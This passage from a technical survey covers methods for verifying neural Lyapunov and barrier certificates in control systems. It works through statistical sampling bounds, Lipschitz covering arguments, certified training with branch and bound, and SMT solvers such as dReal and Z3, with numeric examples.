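Neural networks are not convex in their weights, except in the last layer. If the inner layers are fixed, V(x) is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant. V and its derivatives at a given state are therefore linear in those weights, so each sampled state contributes linear inequalities. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use this linearity for stochastic differential equations, in which random noise acts on the state continuously. They first train the whole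 network in the usual way, then fix everything except the last layer and choose its weights with a linear program. If the inner layers or the controller were also variables, the constraints would be nonlinear and the theorem would not apply.

The certificate V gives a lower bound on the probability that a system reaches a goal before it enters an unsafe region. V must be non-negative everywhere, at most 1 at the starting states and at least b at the unsafe states, and its expected rate of change must be negative until the system reaches the goal or the unsafe region. The probability of success is then at least 1 − 1/b, so the linear program maximizes b.

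For a ten-dimensional test system and a million samples, this took 94 seconds on a single processor thread and gave ε = 0.00013 with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹. The same paper's method of bounding the conditions over whole cells of the state space needed almost 32 hours for five dimensions. The linear program was also necessary, because when Kong and colleagues kept the pre-trained weights of the last layer, at least one sample violated a constraint in every case study.

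The stated probability of success in ten dimensions was above 0.9999, but this assumes that the constraints also hold inside the small set that the theorem leaves uncovered. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the bound 1 − 1/b requires this assumption, and sampling cannot settle whether it is true. Under uniform sampling in ten dimensions, an uncovered share of 0.00013 could be a cube 41% as wide as the domain in every direction.

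### Compression bounds for the whole network

In *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (2025), Rickard, Abate and Margellos train all the layers and obtain a bound without requiring convexity. They replace the determining constraints with a compression set, a subset of the training trajectories from which the same algorithm would have produced the same network. The remaining trajectories act like test data because they were not needed to produce the network.

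A counting argument shows why a small compression set is valuable. A set of N trajectories has (N choose c) subsets of size c, and each subset yields one network, which can be tested on the other N − c trajectories. The chance that any network with a failure probability above ε passes its test is at most (N choose c)(1 − ε)^(N−c). For N = 1,000 and c = 5, this bounds the failure probability at about 4% with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵. The bound does not depend on the number of weights or the dimension of the state space. Rickard and colleagues use a sharper theorem with the same structure.

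Their algorithm builds the compression set as it trains. It follows the gradient of the trajectory in the set with the highest loss until a trajectory outside the set has a higher loss and a gradient that points the other way. It then steps along that new trajectory's gradient and adds the trajectory to the set. If the final loss is still too high, an outer loop discards the trajectories in the set and trains again on the rest. Discarded trajectories still count towards the size of the compression set, so lowering the loss this way weakens the bound.

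The experiments are in discrete time and use 1,000 trajectories, a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁵ and averages over five repetitions. For comparison, Rickard and colleagues also bounded the failure rate without a certificate, by counting the trajectories that missed the goal or became unsafe.

| Task | Bound with a certificate | Bound from the direct count |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, two state variables | 0.026 | 0.011 |
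| Stay safe, two state variables | 0.044 | 0.011 |
| Reach a goal and stay safe, two state variables | 0.035 | 0.011 |
| Stay safe, eight state variables | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| Stay safe, with some starting states unsafe | 0.387 | 0.038 |

On the first three tasks, none of the new trajectories violated the certificate's conditions. On the last task, about 1.3% of trajectories were unsafe, so the bound of 0.387 is very loose. Training took roughly two to four hours for each of the first three tasks, while the direct count took a few seconds.

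An engineer who only wants to know how often the system fails should therefore count failures and skip the certificate. Rickard and colleagues concede that the direct count is a valid alternative, but defend the certificate as useful in itself and as a step towards designing controllers. Boffi and colleagues, for example, built a controller from a V learned for a damped pendulum, and it kept the pendulum near its equilibrium under unknown disturbances of varying strength.

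The bound also relies on conditions that do not involve the dynamics, such as the sign of V on the unsafe set. Rickard and colleagues check these conditions on a dense set of points, so V could have the wrong sign between those points. A verifier could check them without a model of the system, because they depend only on the network.

In continuous time, a trajectory can also break the condition between two recorded moments. *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis* (2025), by Rickard, Abate and Margellos, tightens the condition by an amount proportional to the longest gap between recordings. This requires Lipschitz constants for the dynamics and the certificate's gradient. For a jet engine model with two state variables, the method used 1,000 trajectories to bound the risk at 1.5% with 99% confidence. An older method that also uses Lipschitz constants needed 257,149 samples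 for the same confidence, but its conclusion covers every trajectory. For a system with four state variables, the older method would give no useful result even with 10¹⁹ samples. The new method bounded the risk at 21% using 100 trajectories, which is weak support for a safety claim.

### Where the violations are

All these bounds limit the probability of a violation under the distribution that generated the samples. If the system's starting states follow a different distribution in use, the bound changes. Suppose the system operates only in a region that made up 1% of the training distribution. A violation set with a probability of 0.1% could lie entirely inside that region and fill a tenth of it. If the region made up less than 0.1%, the violation set could cover all of it.

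The meaning of a statistical bound also depends on whether the samples are states or trajectories. Consider a system on a disc of radius 1 whose trajectories all converge to the centre, and suppose V rises along them in a ring 0.001 wide at distance 0.5 from the centre. The ring fills only a thousandth of the disc, but three quarters of the starting states are outside it, and every trajectory from those states must cross it. A bound on the fraction of violating states would allow this ring. Boffi and colleagues and Rickard and colleagues bound the fraction of violating trajectories, so their ε is more meaningful for a dynamical system because it would exclude such a ring.

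Neither kind of statistical guarantee shows where the violations are, so an engineer cannot shrink the level set to avoid them. An adversary who can choose the starting state has no reason to follow the training distribution, and the PGD search in the ablation by Li and colleagues showed that a small ε does not make a violation hard to find. Samari and colleagues concede that the scenario approach cannot exclude rare but critical violations, and that no finite number of samples brings ε to zero.

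A bound on the failure rate can be enough when the starting states really are random and nobody selects them to cause harm. If the pushes that a walking robot meets resemble those in the test, a limit of 1.11% is informative, and the engineer can weigh it against the harm a fall would do. The chance of at least one failure still grows with the number of starts. If each start has a failure probability of 0.001, that chance is 63% over a thousand independent starts, though the robot need not fail when the certificate does.

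The better argument for sampling is that it needs no equations. An SMT solver or a sum-of-squares program needs the dynamics as a formula, and there may be no usable formula for a legged robot in a physics simulator, with feet that strike the ground and perhaps a large network as its controller. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, likewise say the choice of method depends largely on whether closed-form dynamics are available and on the number of state variables. Boffi and colleagues need only recorded trajectories, but their theory requires each one to start from an independent random state. Samari and colleagues consider this slow and disruptive on real equipment, so in practice the method is best suited to simulators.

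## Losses and margins that extend from points to regions

A statistical bound always allows a small set of states that violate the condition. Ruling out such a set requires information about the states between the samples. Zero loss certifies the network if there is a proven limit on how fast the condition can change from one state to the next, the loss includes a margin, and the samples are close enough together.

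### The covering argument

Write the condition as g(x) < 0, where g is the Lie derivative ∇V(x)·f(x) in the case of a Lyapunov function. Suppose that

- g(xᵢ) ≤ −γ at every sample xᵢ, for some margin γ > 0,
- every state in the region lies within a distance r of some sample,
- |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two states x and y in the region.

The number L is a Lipschitz constant of g, an upper bound on how fast g changes per unit of distance. For any state x, let xᵢ be the nearest sample. Then

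g(x) ≤ g(xᵢ) + L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ −γ + Lr

If Lr is less than γ, the right-hand side is negative, so the condition holds at x. Because x was an arbitrary point in the region, the condition holds everywhere in it.

The matching loss is the average of max(0, g(xᵢ) + γ) over the samples. When it is zero, the first assumption holds. The engineer has to establish the other two separately, which usually means placing the samples on a grid instead of drawing them at random.

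*Data-Driven Stability and Optimality Certificates for Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, by Montenegro, Leudo and Sanfelice, applies this approach to systems that both move continuously and jump, for example at an impact. It certifies stability only "in a practical sense", close to the target but not exactly at it, because no fixed margin can hold right up to an equilibrium.

The main obstacle is the number of samples. For the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ with L = 10 and γ = 0.1, r has to be just under 0.01 if distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate (the maximum norm). Each sample then covers a cube about 0.02 wide, so the grid needs about 100 samples along each axis, or about 100ⁿ in total.

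| State variables | Samples for L = 10 | Samples if the best proven bound is L = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁵ |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ |

The last column shows the effect of a loose bound. If the true constant is 10 but the engineer can prove only 40, the grid needs four times as many samples along each axis, which is 4,096 times as many over six axes. At a billion evaluations per second, one pass over the grid then takes 47 days instead of 17 minutes.

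### Why an estimate of L is not enough

Estimating L from the samples, as the steepest change between neighbours, can give a value that is far too low. The rippled candidate for x′ = −x is an example. At its twenty samples the Lie derivative is exactly −2x², so the steepest change between neighbours is 3.8 per unit of distance. The samples are 0.1 apart, so r is 0.05 and the covering argument would require a margin above 0.19. Every sample from 0.4 outwards has a margin of at least 0.32. The argument would therefore certify every state between 0.35 and 1, even though V rises at a rate of 1.15 at x = 0.575.

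The true Lipschitz constant is about 201. With that value, Lr is about 10 and no sample has a margin above 2, so the argument correctly certifies nothing. Like the original loss, the estimate fails because it uses only the samples, where the ripple does not show up.

Assuming that a Lipschitz constant L exists is also not enough, because the argument needs its value. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) criticizes a 2020 paper by Jin and others that considered verification in theory but assumed a Lipschitz constant without computing it in practice.

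### Proving a Lipschitz constant

For the Lie derivative, a proven constant has to cover both the network and the dynamics. The difference between two states splits into two parts:

g(x) − g(y) = ∇V(x)·(f(x) − f(y)) + (∇V(x) − ∇V(y))·f(y)

Let G and F be upper bounds on the sizes of ∇V and f over the region, and let H and L_f be Lipschitz constants of ∇V and f there. Then L = G·L_f + F·H is a Lipschitz constant for g. Because f includes the controller, a neural controller needs a proven bound as well. A ReLU network for V generally has no finite H, because its gradient jumps at the kinks.

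The decrease condition is easier to handle in discrete time because it compares V at the current state with V at the next one. It doesn't involve the gradient of V, so V can be a ReLU network. If L_V and L_f are Lipschitz constants for V and the dynamics f, then L_V·(L_f + 1) is a valid Lipschitz constant for the change in V over one step.

*Formal Synthesis of Certifiably Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Certificates* (Wang, Wu and Singh, 2026) bounds the Lipschitz constant L_V in the standard way, by the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices. A matrix's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The bound is valid for ReLU, tanh and other activations whose slope never exceeds 1, but it can be far too large. For example, suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave vectors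 with positive coordinates unchanged, so the Lipschitz constant on those vectors is 1, while the product of the norms is 4.

This bound also applies to Euclidean distance. Converting it to the maximum norm, which suits a grid, multiplies it by √n. In six dimensions, this conversion alone increases the number of samples by a factor of 216.

A training loss can reduce the Lipschitz constant L_V. Wang, Wu and Singh add the penalty max(0, ‖W₁‖·…·‖W_ℓ‖ − τ), which is zero when the product of the weight norms is at most τ. They want V to decrease even if a disturbance moves the next state by up to δ. If V falls by at least ε at every step without a disturbance, it falls by at least ε − L_V·δ with a disturbance, so the certificate tolerates any δ below ε/L_V. This inequality has the same form as the one used to cover the gaps between samples, with disturbed next states in place of unsampled states.

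One of the losses used by Wang, Wu and Singh requires a decrease of at least ε + L_V·δ at each sample. Their theorem for zero loss covers only the sampled states, so it does not show whether the condition holds elsewhere. To address unsampled states, they train in a loop that searches for counterexamples. On a pendulum and a two-dimensional docking task, they report that their methods raised the certified size of the disturbance by up to 4.6 times over the baseline. They also report that the success rate under strong disturbances rose by up to 2.4 times.

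### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant

With a penalty, the network's Lipschitz constant can still change as the weights change. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) fix the constant before training. In the simplest construction they consider, each layer divides its weight matrix by the matrix's spectral norm, so no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Scaling the input and output then gives the whole network the constant the engineer chose.

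The Lipschitz limit restricts the controller more than it restricts the Lyapunov function V. On a bounded region, any smooth Lyapunov function can be scaled down to meet the limit and will still be a Lyapunov function. Scaling V down does not reduce the number of samples needed, however, because it also shrinks the margin γ, and only the ratio L/γ matters for the grid. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are less expressive than unconstrained ones, and suggest a larger constant for the controller where the limit is too tight.

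What they gain is a set of explicit bounds on the second and third derivatives of the network. These matter because a single global L charges every part of the region for the steepest slope anywhere. The slope of g at a sample is easy to compute exactly, and only the change in that slope needs a bound. If s is the slope at xᵢ and K limits how fast the slope changes, then within a distance r

g(x) ≤ g(xᵢ) + s·r + K·r²/2

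Suppose γ = 0.1 and K = 10, and the slope is 1 at one sample but reaches 10 elsewhere. With the local slope and a bound on the second derivatives of g, that sample covers a radius of 0.073 instead of 0.01. If every sample in six dimensions covered this larger radius, the grid would need fewer points by a factor of about 150,000. Since g already contains the first derivatives of V, bounding its second derivatives requires the third derivatives of V.

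Wei and colleagues still train on samples, with small margins in the loss. A separate check after training provides the guarantee. It splits the region into boxes and applies the higher-order bounds to each box. They tested the method on six systems, including a cartpole, a drone in a vertical plane and a robot arm.

### Training on cells instead of samples

The loss can also cover regions directly. This method divides the domain into cells and computes, for each cell q, an upper bound ḡ(q) on g(x) over every x in q. Bound propagation computes these bounds by passing a range of inputs through the network layer by layer. The training loss is the average of max(0, ḡ(q)) over the cells. Because the cells fill the domain, a zero loss means that no state in it violates the condition. The bounds are differentiable in the weights, so ordinary gradient descent can reduce them.

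The guarantee depends on including the bounds in the loss. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues also compute bounds over cells during training, but they use the cells that fail to decide where to add samples. In their method, zero loss still covers only the sampled points, and the proof comes from the bounds computed alongside the loss.

A guaranteed upper bound is usually larger than the true maximum. For example, in a discrete-time system where each state is 0.9 times the previous one, V = x² changes by 0.81x² − x² = −0.19x² per step, which is negative everywhere except at zero. On the cell from 0.4 to 0.6, the first term is at most 0.81 × 0.36 ≈ 0.29 and the second is at least 0.16, so bounding them separately gives an upper bound of +0.13 on the change. The cell incurs a penalty although it contains no violation, because the calculation combines the next state from x = 0.6 with the current state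 x = 0.4. Splitting the cell into five equal parts makes all five bounds negative. Cells closer to zero have to be narrower, in proportion to x.

### Certified training with branch and bound

The necessary cell width varies over the domain, so a uniform grid wastes most of its cells. CT-BaB, a method by Shi and colleagues, starts from a coarse grid and splits cells during training. Its discrete-time condition requires each step from inside the level set V(x) < ρ to reduce V by a fixed fraction and keep the state inside the domain. After each epoch, CT-BaB halves every cell whose bound on the violation of this condition is still positive, along the axis that gives the lowest loss.

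Training with a bound-based loss can reach a degenerate solution in which V is so large that almost no states lie in the level set. The condition then holds because it applies to almost no states. Shi and colleagues add a term that penalises the network when too few random states fall inside the level set.

In their experiments, some bounds did not become negative during training. A separate verifier, α,β-CROWN, then split the remaining cells further and proved the condition for every system.

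| System | State variables | Cells at the start | Cells at the end | Cells proven by the end of training | Cells visited by the final verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 58,080 | 68,686 | 99.9993% | 12 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 12,480 | 3,795,905 | 99.95% | 17,940 |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 46,336 | 29,015,573 | 95.6% | 154,390,951 |
| Drone with estimated state | 8 | 44,032 | 20,448,758 | 94.0% | 2,745,392,253 |

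In the last row, the controller estimates the state from sensor readings, and the estimation errors count as additional state variables. For this system, an earlier method by Yang and others, which trains on individual counterexamples, took 7.5 minutes for training and 8.9 hours for verification. The method by Shi and colleagues took 2 hours for training and 0.8 hours for verification, and it certified a region of attraction 164 times larger. Verification was this fast only because the verifier started from the cells that training had produced. When it started from the whole domain, it did not finish in 12 hours.

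On the drone with six state variables, verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, but training time rose from 8 minutes to an hour and a half, so the total was slightly longer. The certified region was 16 times larger, which is a better reason than speed to use the method on that system.

For the cartpole and both drones, V is a quadratic function, and only the controller and the estimator (where there is one) are neural networks, with eight neurons in each hidden layer. The region certified for the eight-variable system still fills only about a tenth of a percent of the training domain, although in eight dimensions a box with that share of the volume is 43% as wide as the domain along each axis.

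### Zero loss as a proof for noisy systems

Kong and colleagues apply this idea to the same stochastic systems on which they tested the scenario approach, and train until the loss is exactly zero. Their loss has one penalty for each of the same four conditions on V, computed from guaranteed bounds over each cell instead of values at samples. Because of the noise, the expected rate of change of V includes its second derivatives, so the networks use smooth sigmoid units. Training doesn't need sampled states, although a first round on samples gives it a better starting point.

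If the loss reaches zero, V is valid and the guaranteed probability of success follows. Kong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a network satisfies all the conditions strictly, its loss tends to zero as the cells shrink, provided that the bounds become exact in the limit. This is because strict inequalities on a closed and bounded set hold with some positive margin, and the error in the bounds is smaller than that margin once the cells are small enough. In their tests with a given controller, the equilibrium does not rule out such a margin because it lies inside the goal, where the expected decrease is not required. The converse does not guarantee that gradient descent will find such a network.

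The algorithm limits the number of cells by splitting only those that violate a condition most and merging neighbouring cells that satisfy a condition by a comfortable margin. The test system has linear dynamics and noise proportional to the state, so its dimension can be increased without changing anything else. The figures are averages over five runs, each of which certified a success probability of at least 0.95.

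| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method by Neustroev and others, which trains on samples and checks cells afterwards, used 92,911 cells in two dimensions and ran out of memory in three. The adaptive division is clearly better, and in five dimensions it used no more cells than a uniform grid with 13 cells per axis. The time still rose steeply with dimension, even though the networks for four and five dimensions had a smaller second layer than the others.

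The difficulty of training depends on the dynamics as well as the dimension. Kong and colleagues also trained a controller and a certificate together for the XV-15, a tilt-rotor aircraft that has to pass from near-hover to forward flight. Their model has only three state variables, but the aerodynamics are complicated, and training took almost 23 hours and used 167,411 cells.

### What a positive loss means

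When the loss is computed from bounds over cells, a value of zero proves that the condition holds throughout those cells. A positive value is ambiguous, because a loose bound can penalise a cell that contains no violations, as in the example with five parts. The algorithm of Kong and colleagues returns "UNSAT" if some loss remains when it reaches its computing limit. In logic, that word means that no solution exists, but here a finer division or longer training might still succeed. A positive sampled loss identifies a state that violates the condition, or at least lacks the required margin, but a sampled loss of zero proves little about the states that were not sampled. Shi and colleagues use both kinds of loss, adding to the bound on each cell a small penalty for the worst violation that a PGD search finds inside it.

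Splitting the state space also becomes impractical as the dimension grows, and better bounds only delay this. Halving the width of every cell doubles the number of cells in one dimension and multiplies it by 256 in eight. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like earlier work, handles only low-dimensional systems, and that verification may fail when the dimension is too large. They suggest splitting on the activations inside the network as well as on its inputs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on using the verifier for control, cites CT-BaB and newer ways of tightening bounds, including one that uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a cell.

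## How an SMT solver checks every state

Certified training includes proven bounds in the loss. Chang et al. and Abate et al. instead train on samples and then give the finished network to an SMT solver, which searches the whole region for a state that violates a condition. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the condition holds everywhere in the region.

### Turning "every state" into "some state"

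For a Lyapunov function on a region D, the statement to prove is

for every x in D other than 0: V(x) > 0 and ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0

Training is over at this point, so the weights are fixed numbers and the state x is the only unknown. If the solver had to find the weights too, the formula would begin "there are weights such that for every state", and mixing the two kinds of quantifier makes a formula much harder to solve. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018), in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals*, developed a method for such formulas, which has to run its own search for counterexamples inside the solver. With fixed weights only "for every state" remains, and negating the statement turns it into a search:

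there is an x in D other than 0 with V(x) ≤ 0 or ∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ 0

An "or" is true when either side is true, so Abate and colleagues split the formula into two queries and run them independently. One searches for a state with V(x) ≤ 0, and the other for a state with ∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ 0. A solution to either query is a counterexample. If neither has a solution, V is a Lyapunov function on D. The condition V(0) = 0 needs no query because their networks satisfy it by construction. For a barrier certificate h, splitting the formula gives three queries: a permitted starting state with h(x) > 0, an unsafe state with h(x) ≤ 0, and a state with ∇h(x)·f(x) > −α(h(x)).

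Negation also catches the flat spots that the sampled loss ignores, because the opposite of "less than zero" is "at least zero". For the system x′ = −x(x − 0.5)² with V = x², the second query has the solution x = 0.5, which is the unwanted equilibrium. If V = 0, every state is a solution to the first query.

### Exact answers for polynomials

If V and the dynamics are polynomials, a solver can settle these queries exactly, because a polynomial in one variable can change sign only at its roots. In the example with the second equilibrium, the Lie derivative −2x²(x − 0.5)² has roots at 0 and 0.5. They divide the interval from −1 to 1 into three open stretches and two single points, and the sign is constant on each of these five pieces. The query excludes x = 0, so one test in each of the other four pieces is enough. The Lie derivative is negative at −0.5, 0.25 and 0.75, but zero at 0.5, which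 is a counterexample. These four tests decide the query for every state in the interval, without a margin or a Lipschitz constant.

With several variables, the pieces are cells bounded by curves and surfaces. Cylindrical algebraic decomposition divides the space into finitely many cells on which every polynomial in the formula has a constant sign, then tests one point in each. Its running time can grow doubly exponentially with the number of variables. *More is Less* (Promies, Nalbach and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used successor, NLSAT, that avoids computing all the cells. NLSAT assigns values to one variable at a time, and when a value fails, it also rules out other values that fail for the same reason. For example, if x² + y² < 1 has to hold and the solver tries x = 2, then y² would have to be less than −3, which is impossible. Every x above 1 fails in the same way, so the solver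 rules out all of those values at once. *Deciding the Consistency of Non-Linear Real Arithmetic Constraints* (Ábrahám, 2020) presents a related algorithm that collects such ruled-out regions until it finds a solution or the regions cover the whole space.

Abate and colleagues check their candidates with the solver Z3, whose nonlinear arithmetic is sound and complete for polynomials. If Z3 reports that no state violates the condition, that is a proof, and any violation it reports is real. Z3 can also handle unbounded regions. But the activation functions and the dynamics have to be polynomials, which excludes tanh networks and the pendulum, whose equation contains a sine.

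### A tolerance for sine and tanh

No algorithm can decide every formula that contains a sine. The zeros of sin(πx) are exactly the whole numbers, so formulas with sine can express equations over the whole numbers, which no algorithm can solve in general. Even when x is limited to a bounded region, a computer can approximate a sine or a tanh as closely as we like, but no finite number of digits distinguishes a value of exactly zero from a tiny nonzero one.

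Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, get around this by allowing an error in only one of the two answers. They pick a tolerance δ > 0 and loosen every constraint by that amount. For example, f(x) = 0 becomes |f(x)| ≤ δ, and ∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 becomes ∇V(x)·f(x) ≥ −δ. A solver is delta-complete if it always stops with one of these answers, and the answer is correct:

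- "unsat", meaning that the original formula has no solution,
- "δ-sat", meaning that the loosened formula has one.

For the query about the Lie derivative, the result depends on M, the largest value that the Lie derivative takes in the region.

| Largest Lie derivative M | The decrease condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| M ≥ 0 | Fails somewhere | δ-sat |
| −δ ≤ M < 0 | Holds, with a margin of at most δ | Either one |
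| M < −δ | Holds, with a margin above δ | unsat |

A delta-complete solver therefore never certifies an invalid network, but it can fail to certify a valid one whose margin is small. Gao and colleagues recommend trying again with a smaller δ in that case. If the Lie derivative is negative everywhere on a closed and bounded region, M is a fixed negative number, so a small enough δ always gives "unsat".

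Their proof that this kind of solver exists is a version of the covering argument. It uses a grid so fine that f provably changes by less than δ/4 between any state and some nearby grid point, and computes f at each grid point to within δ/8. If some computed value is below δ/2 in absolute value, then |f| is below 5δ/8 at that point, and the loosened constraint has a solution. If every computed value is at least δ/2 in absolute value, then |f| is at least 3δ/8 on the grid and more than δ/8 everywhere else, so f is zero nowhere. In more than a few dimensions, this grid has too many points for a real solver to check, so the solver needs a way to rule out large regions at once.

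### Interval constraint propagation

dReal, the solver that Chang and colleagues use, does this by evaluating functions on whole boxes of states. Interval arithmetic supplies the rules. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], for instance, and their product runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of endpoints. The resulting interval contains every value that the function takes in the box, though like the bounds in certified training it is usually too wide. Rounding the endpoints outward keeps this true on a computer.

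The solver keeps a stack of boxes, which at first holds only the whole region, and repeats the following steps:

1. Take a box from the stack and cut away any part where the intervals show that a constraint cannot hold. This is called pruning.
2. If nothing is left, go on to the next box.
3. If the remaining box is wider than a preset limit, split it in two and put both halves on the stack.
4. If it is narrower than that, stop and return "δ-sat" with this box.

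If the stack runs out, the solver returns "unsat". Gao and colleagues illustrate pruning with the constraint x − y² = 0, where x is between 1 and 2 and y is between 0 and 4. For y between 2 and 4, the left-hand side lies between −15 and −2 and cannot be zero, so the solver cuts the interval for y down to [0, 2]. Gao and colleagues also prove that, with a suitable width limit, the procedure is delta-complete if and only if pruning never enlarges a box, never discards a true solution, and never keeps a box on which the intervals already rule out a solution. An "unsat" answer is a proof because pruning never discards a true solution.

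The solver could still contain a bug. According to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014), dReal can write out a logical proof of its answer, which a separate theorem prover can check. Instead of using intervals, *Satisfiability Modulo Transcendental Functions via Incremental Linearization* (2018) approximates sine and similar functions with pieces of straight lines, which follow a slope better than an interval's constant bounds.

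### The two-unit network by hand

The rippled candidate for x′ = −x is small enough to check with pencil and paper. Its Lie derivative is −x·V′(x), where

V′(x) = 2x + 20πc·sin(20πx)

For positive x, the decrease condition holds exactly where V′(x) is positive. V is symmetric, so the positive half of the interval is enough.

With c = 0.05 the factor in front of the sine is π. On the box [0.55, 0.60], 2x lies between 1.1 and 1.2. The angle 20πx runs from 11π to 12π, where the sine goes from 0 down to −1 and back, so

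V′(x) ∈ [1.1 − π, 1.2 + 0] ≈ [−2.04, 1.2]

This interval contains both signs and decides nothing, so the solver splits the box. On the smaller box [0.57, 0.58], 2x lies between 1.14 and 1.16, and the sine between −1 and −0.951. Now

V′(x) ∈ [1.14 − π, 1.16 − 0.951π] ≈ [−2.00, −1.83]

V′ is negative throughout the box, so V rises along the motion at every state in it, at a rate between 1.04 and 1.16. The twenty training samples did not reveal this violation, but a solver that starts from [0, 1] and repeatedly halves the interval can reach a similar box, [0.5625, 0.59375], after five splits.

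With c = 0.001 the ripple is fifty times lower, and the factor is only 0.063. On the box [0.1, 1] we need nothing about the sine except that it lies between −1 and 1:

V′(x) ∈ [0.2 − 0.063, 2 + 0.063] ≈ [0.137, 2.063]

The lower bound is positive, so a single step proves the condition at every state from 0.1 to 1.

The solver cannot prove the condition on a box that includes the equilibrium, such as [0, 1]. A counterexample in this box would need V′(x) ≤ 0, hence 2x ≤ 0.063, so the solver can prune the box to [0, 0.0314]. On that box the angle stays between 0 and π, where the sine is never negative, so a counterexample would need 2x ≤ 0. This leaves only x = 0, which pruning cannot remove because V′(0) = 0. Splitting does not help either. The solver can prove the condition on the right half, but the left half still contains the equilibrium, so the lower bound on V′ there is never above zero,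 however small the box is.

### What a spurious counterexample costs

A solver can answer "δ-sat" and return a state that does not violate the condition. On [0.1, 1], the Lie derivative of the candidate with c = 0.001 is largest at x = 0.1, where it equals −0.02. A delta-complete solver with δ = 0.01 must return "unsat" for this region. With δ = 0.05, it may return x = 0.1 as a solution, because −0.02 is above −0.05. Evaluating the Lie derivative at the returned state shows that it is not a real violation.

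Spurious counterexamples do not invalidate the proof. Chang and colleagues add every returned state to the training data, where a spurious one is just an extra sample. They accept a candidate only after the solver returns "unsat", and that result is exact whichever states the network was trained on.

Spurious counterexamples can add considerable time, though. Under a loss without a margin, a spurious counterexample has zero penalty, so it does not make gradient descent change V there, and the solver may return the same state again. A smaller δ or a loss margin larger than δ prevents this. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* draws new states around the returned box and keeps only those that violate the required condition. It also warns that a margin below the solver's tolerance can slow the check badly.

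An "unsat" result proves something only about the formula that the solver received. For the ducted fan and the balancing robot, Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly after training had converged, to avoid numerical problems in dReal, so the results for those two systems prove only the relaxed conditions.

### Excluding a ball around the equilibrium

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Neural Lyapunov Functions*, point out that the equilibrium satisfies the loosened formula for every δ > 0, because both sides of the inequality are zero there. Nearby states satisfy it too. For the valid candidate with c = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the solver could return any state within about 0.085 of the equilibrium as a spurious counterexample. Reducing δ to 0.0001 shrinks that distance to about 0.004, but no positive δ reduces it to zero.

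Chang and colleagues therefore add the constraint x₁² + … + xₙ² ≥ ε to the query, which excludes a ball of radius √ε around the equilibrium. They keep δ far below ε to reduce the number of spurious counterexamples. dReal also loosens the new constraint, so if δ were as large as ε, the equilibrium would count as a solution again. Chang and colleagues train with ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.01, then repeat the check with ε = 0.04 for the pendulum and 0.01 for the other systems, which gives radii of 0.2 and 0.1. They call disturbances inside the ball physically insignificant, but that understates them for the pendulum, where 0.2 radians is a lean of about 11 degrees.

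A proof that excludes the ball around the equilibrium gives only practical stability, meaning that trajectories end up near the equilibrium. Take a level set of V that lies inside D and contains the ball, and let m be the largest value of V on the ball. Outside the ball, V falls at some minimum rate, so a trajectory from the level set reaches the ball in finite time. It may leave again, but V is at most m when it leaves and falls while it is outside. The trajectory therefore stays in the set where V(x) ≤ m, which can be larger than the ball. Gao and others formally defined stability with a tolerance, called ε-stability, in 2019. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) treats it as an instance of a more general notion.

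The equilibrium may be unstable even if the check succeeds. Consider x′ = x(0.01 − x²) with V = x². The Lie derivative, 2x²(0.01 − x²), is negative whenever |x| is above 0.1, so a check that excludes a ball of radius 0.2 can succeed. But a system that starts close to 0 moves away from it and settles at 0.1 or −0.1.

### A separate proof inside the ball

One remedy is to use a different Lyapunov function near the equilibrium. Almost any smooth system behaves there like its linearisation x′ = Ax, and if that linear system is stable, it has a quadratic Lyapunov function. The proof must then show that the nonlinear remainder g(x) = f(x) − Ax is too small to stop this function from decreasing along the system's trajectories.

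For example, the system x′ = −x + x³ has the interval between −1 and 1 as its region of attraction. With V = x²/2, the Lie derivative is −x² + x⁴. The first term comes from the linear part and the second from the remainder, so V decreases away from the origin if x⁴ ≤ r·x² for some r below 1. At x = 0 this becomes 0 ≤ 0, which causes the same problem for dReal as before. Liu and colleagues avoid it by bounding the slope of the remainder instead of its value. The slope of x³ is 3x², and if 3x² ≤ r throughout an interval around 0, then x⁴ ≤ r·x² there too. At x = 0 the new condition is 0 ≤ r, which holds by a margin much larger than δ. This stricter condition certifies states only up to a distance of about 0.577 from the origin, instead of 1, but the network can cover the rest.

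In n dimensions the local function is xᵀPx, where P solves PA + AᵀP = −Q for a chosen positive definite matrix Q. The solver has to prove that 2‖P·Dg‖ ≤ r, where Dg is the matrix of partial derivatives of g and r is less than the smallest eigenvalue of Q. For the reversed Van der Pol oscillator, a common test system with two state variables, Liu and colleagues proved this inequality on the ellipse xᵀPx ≤ 0.29.

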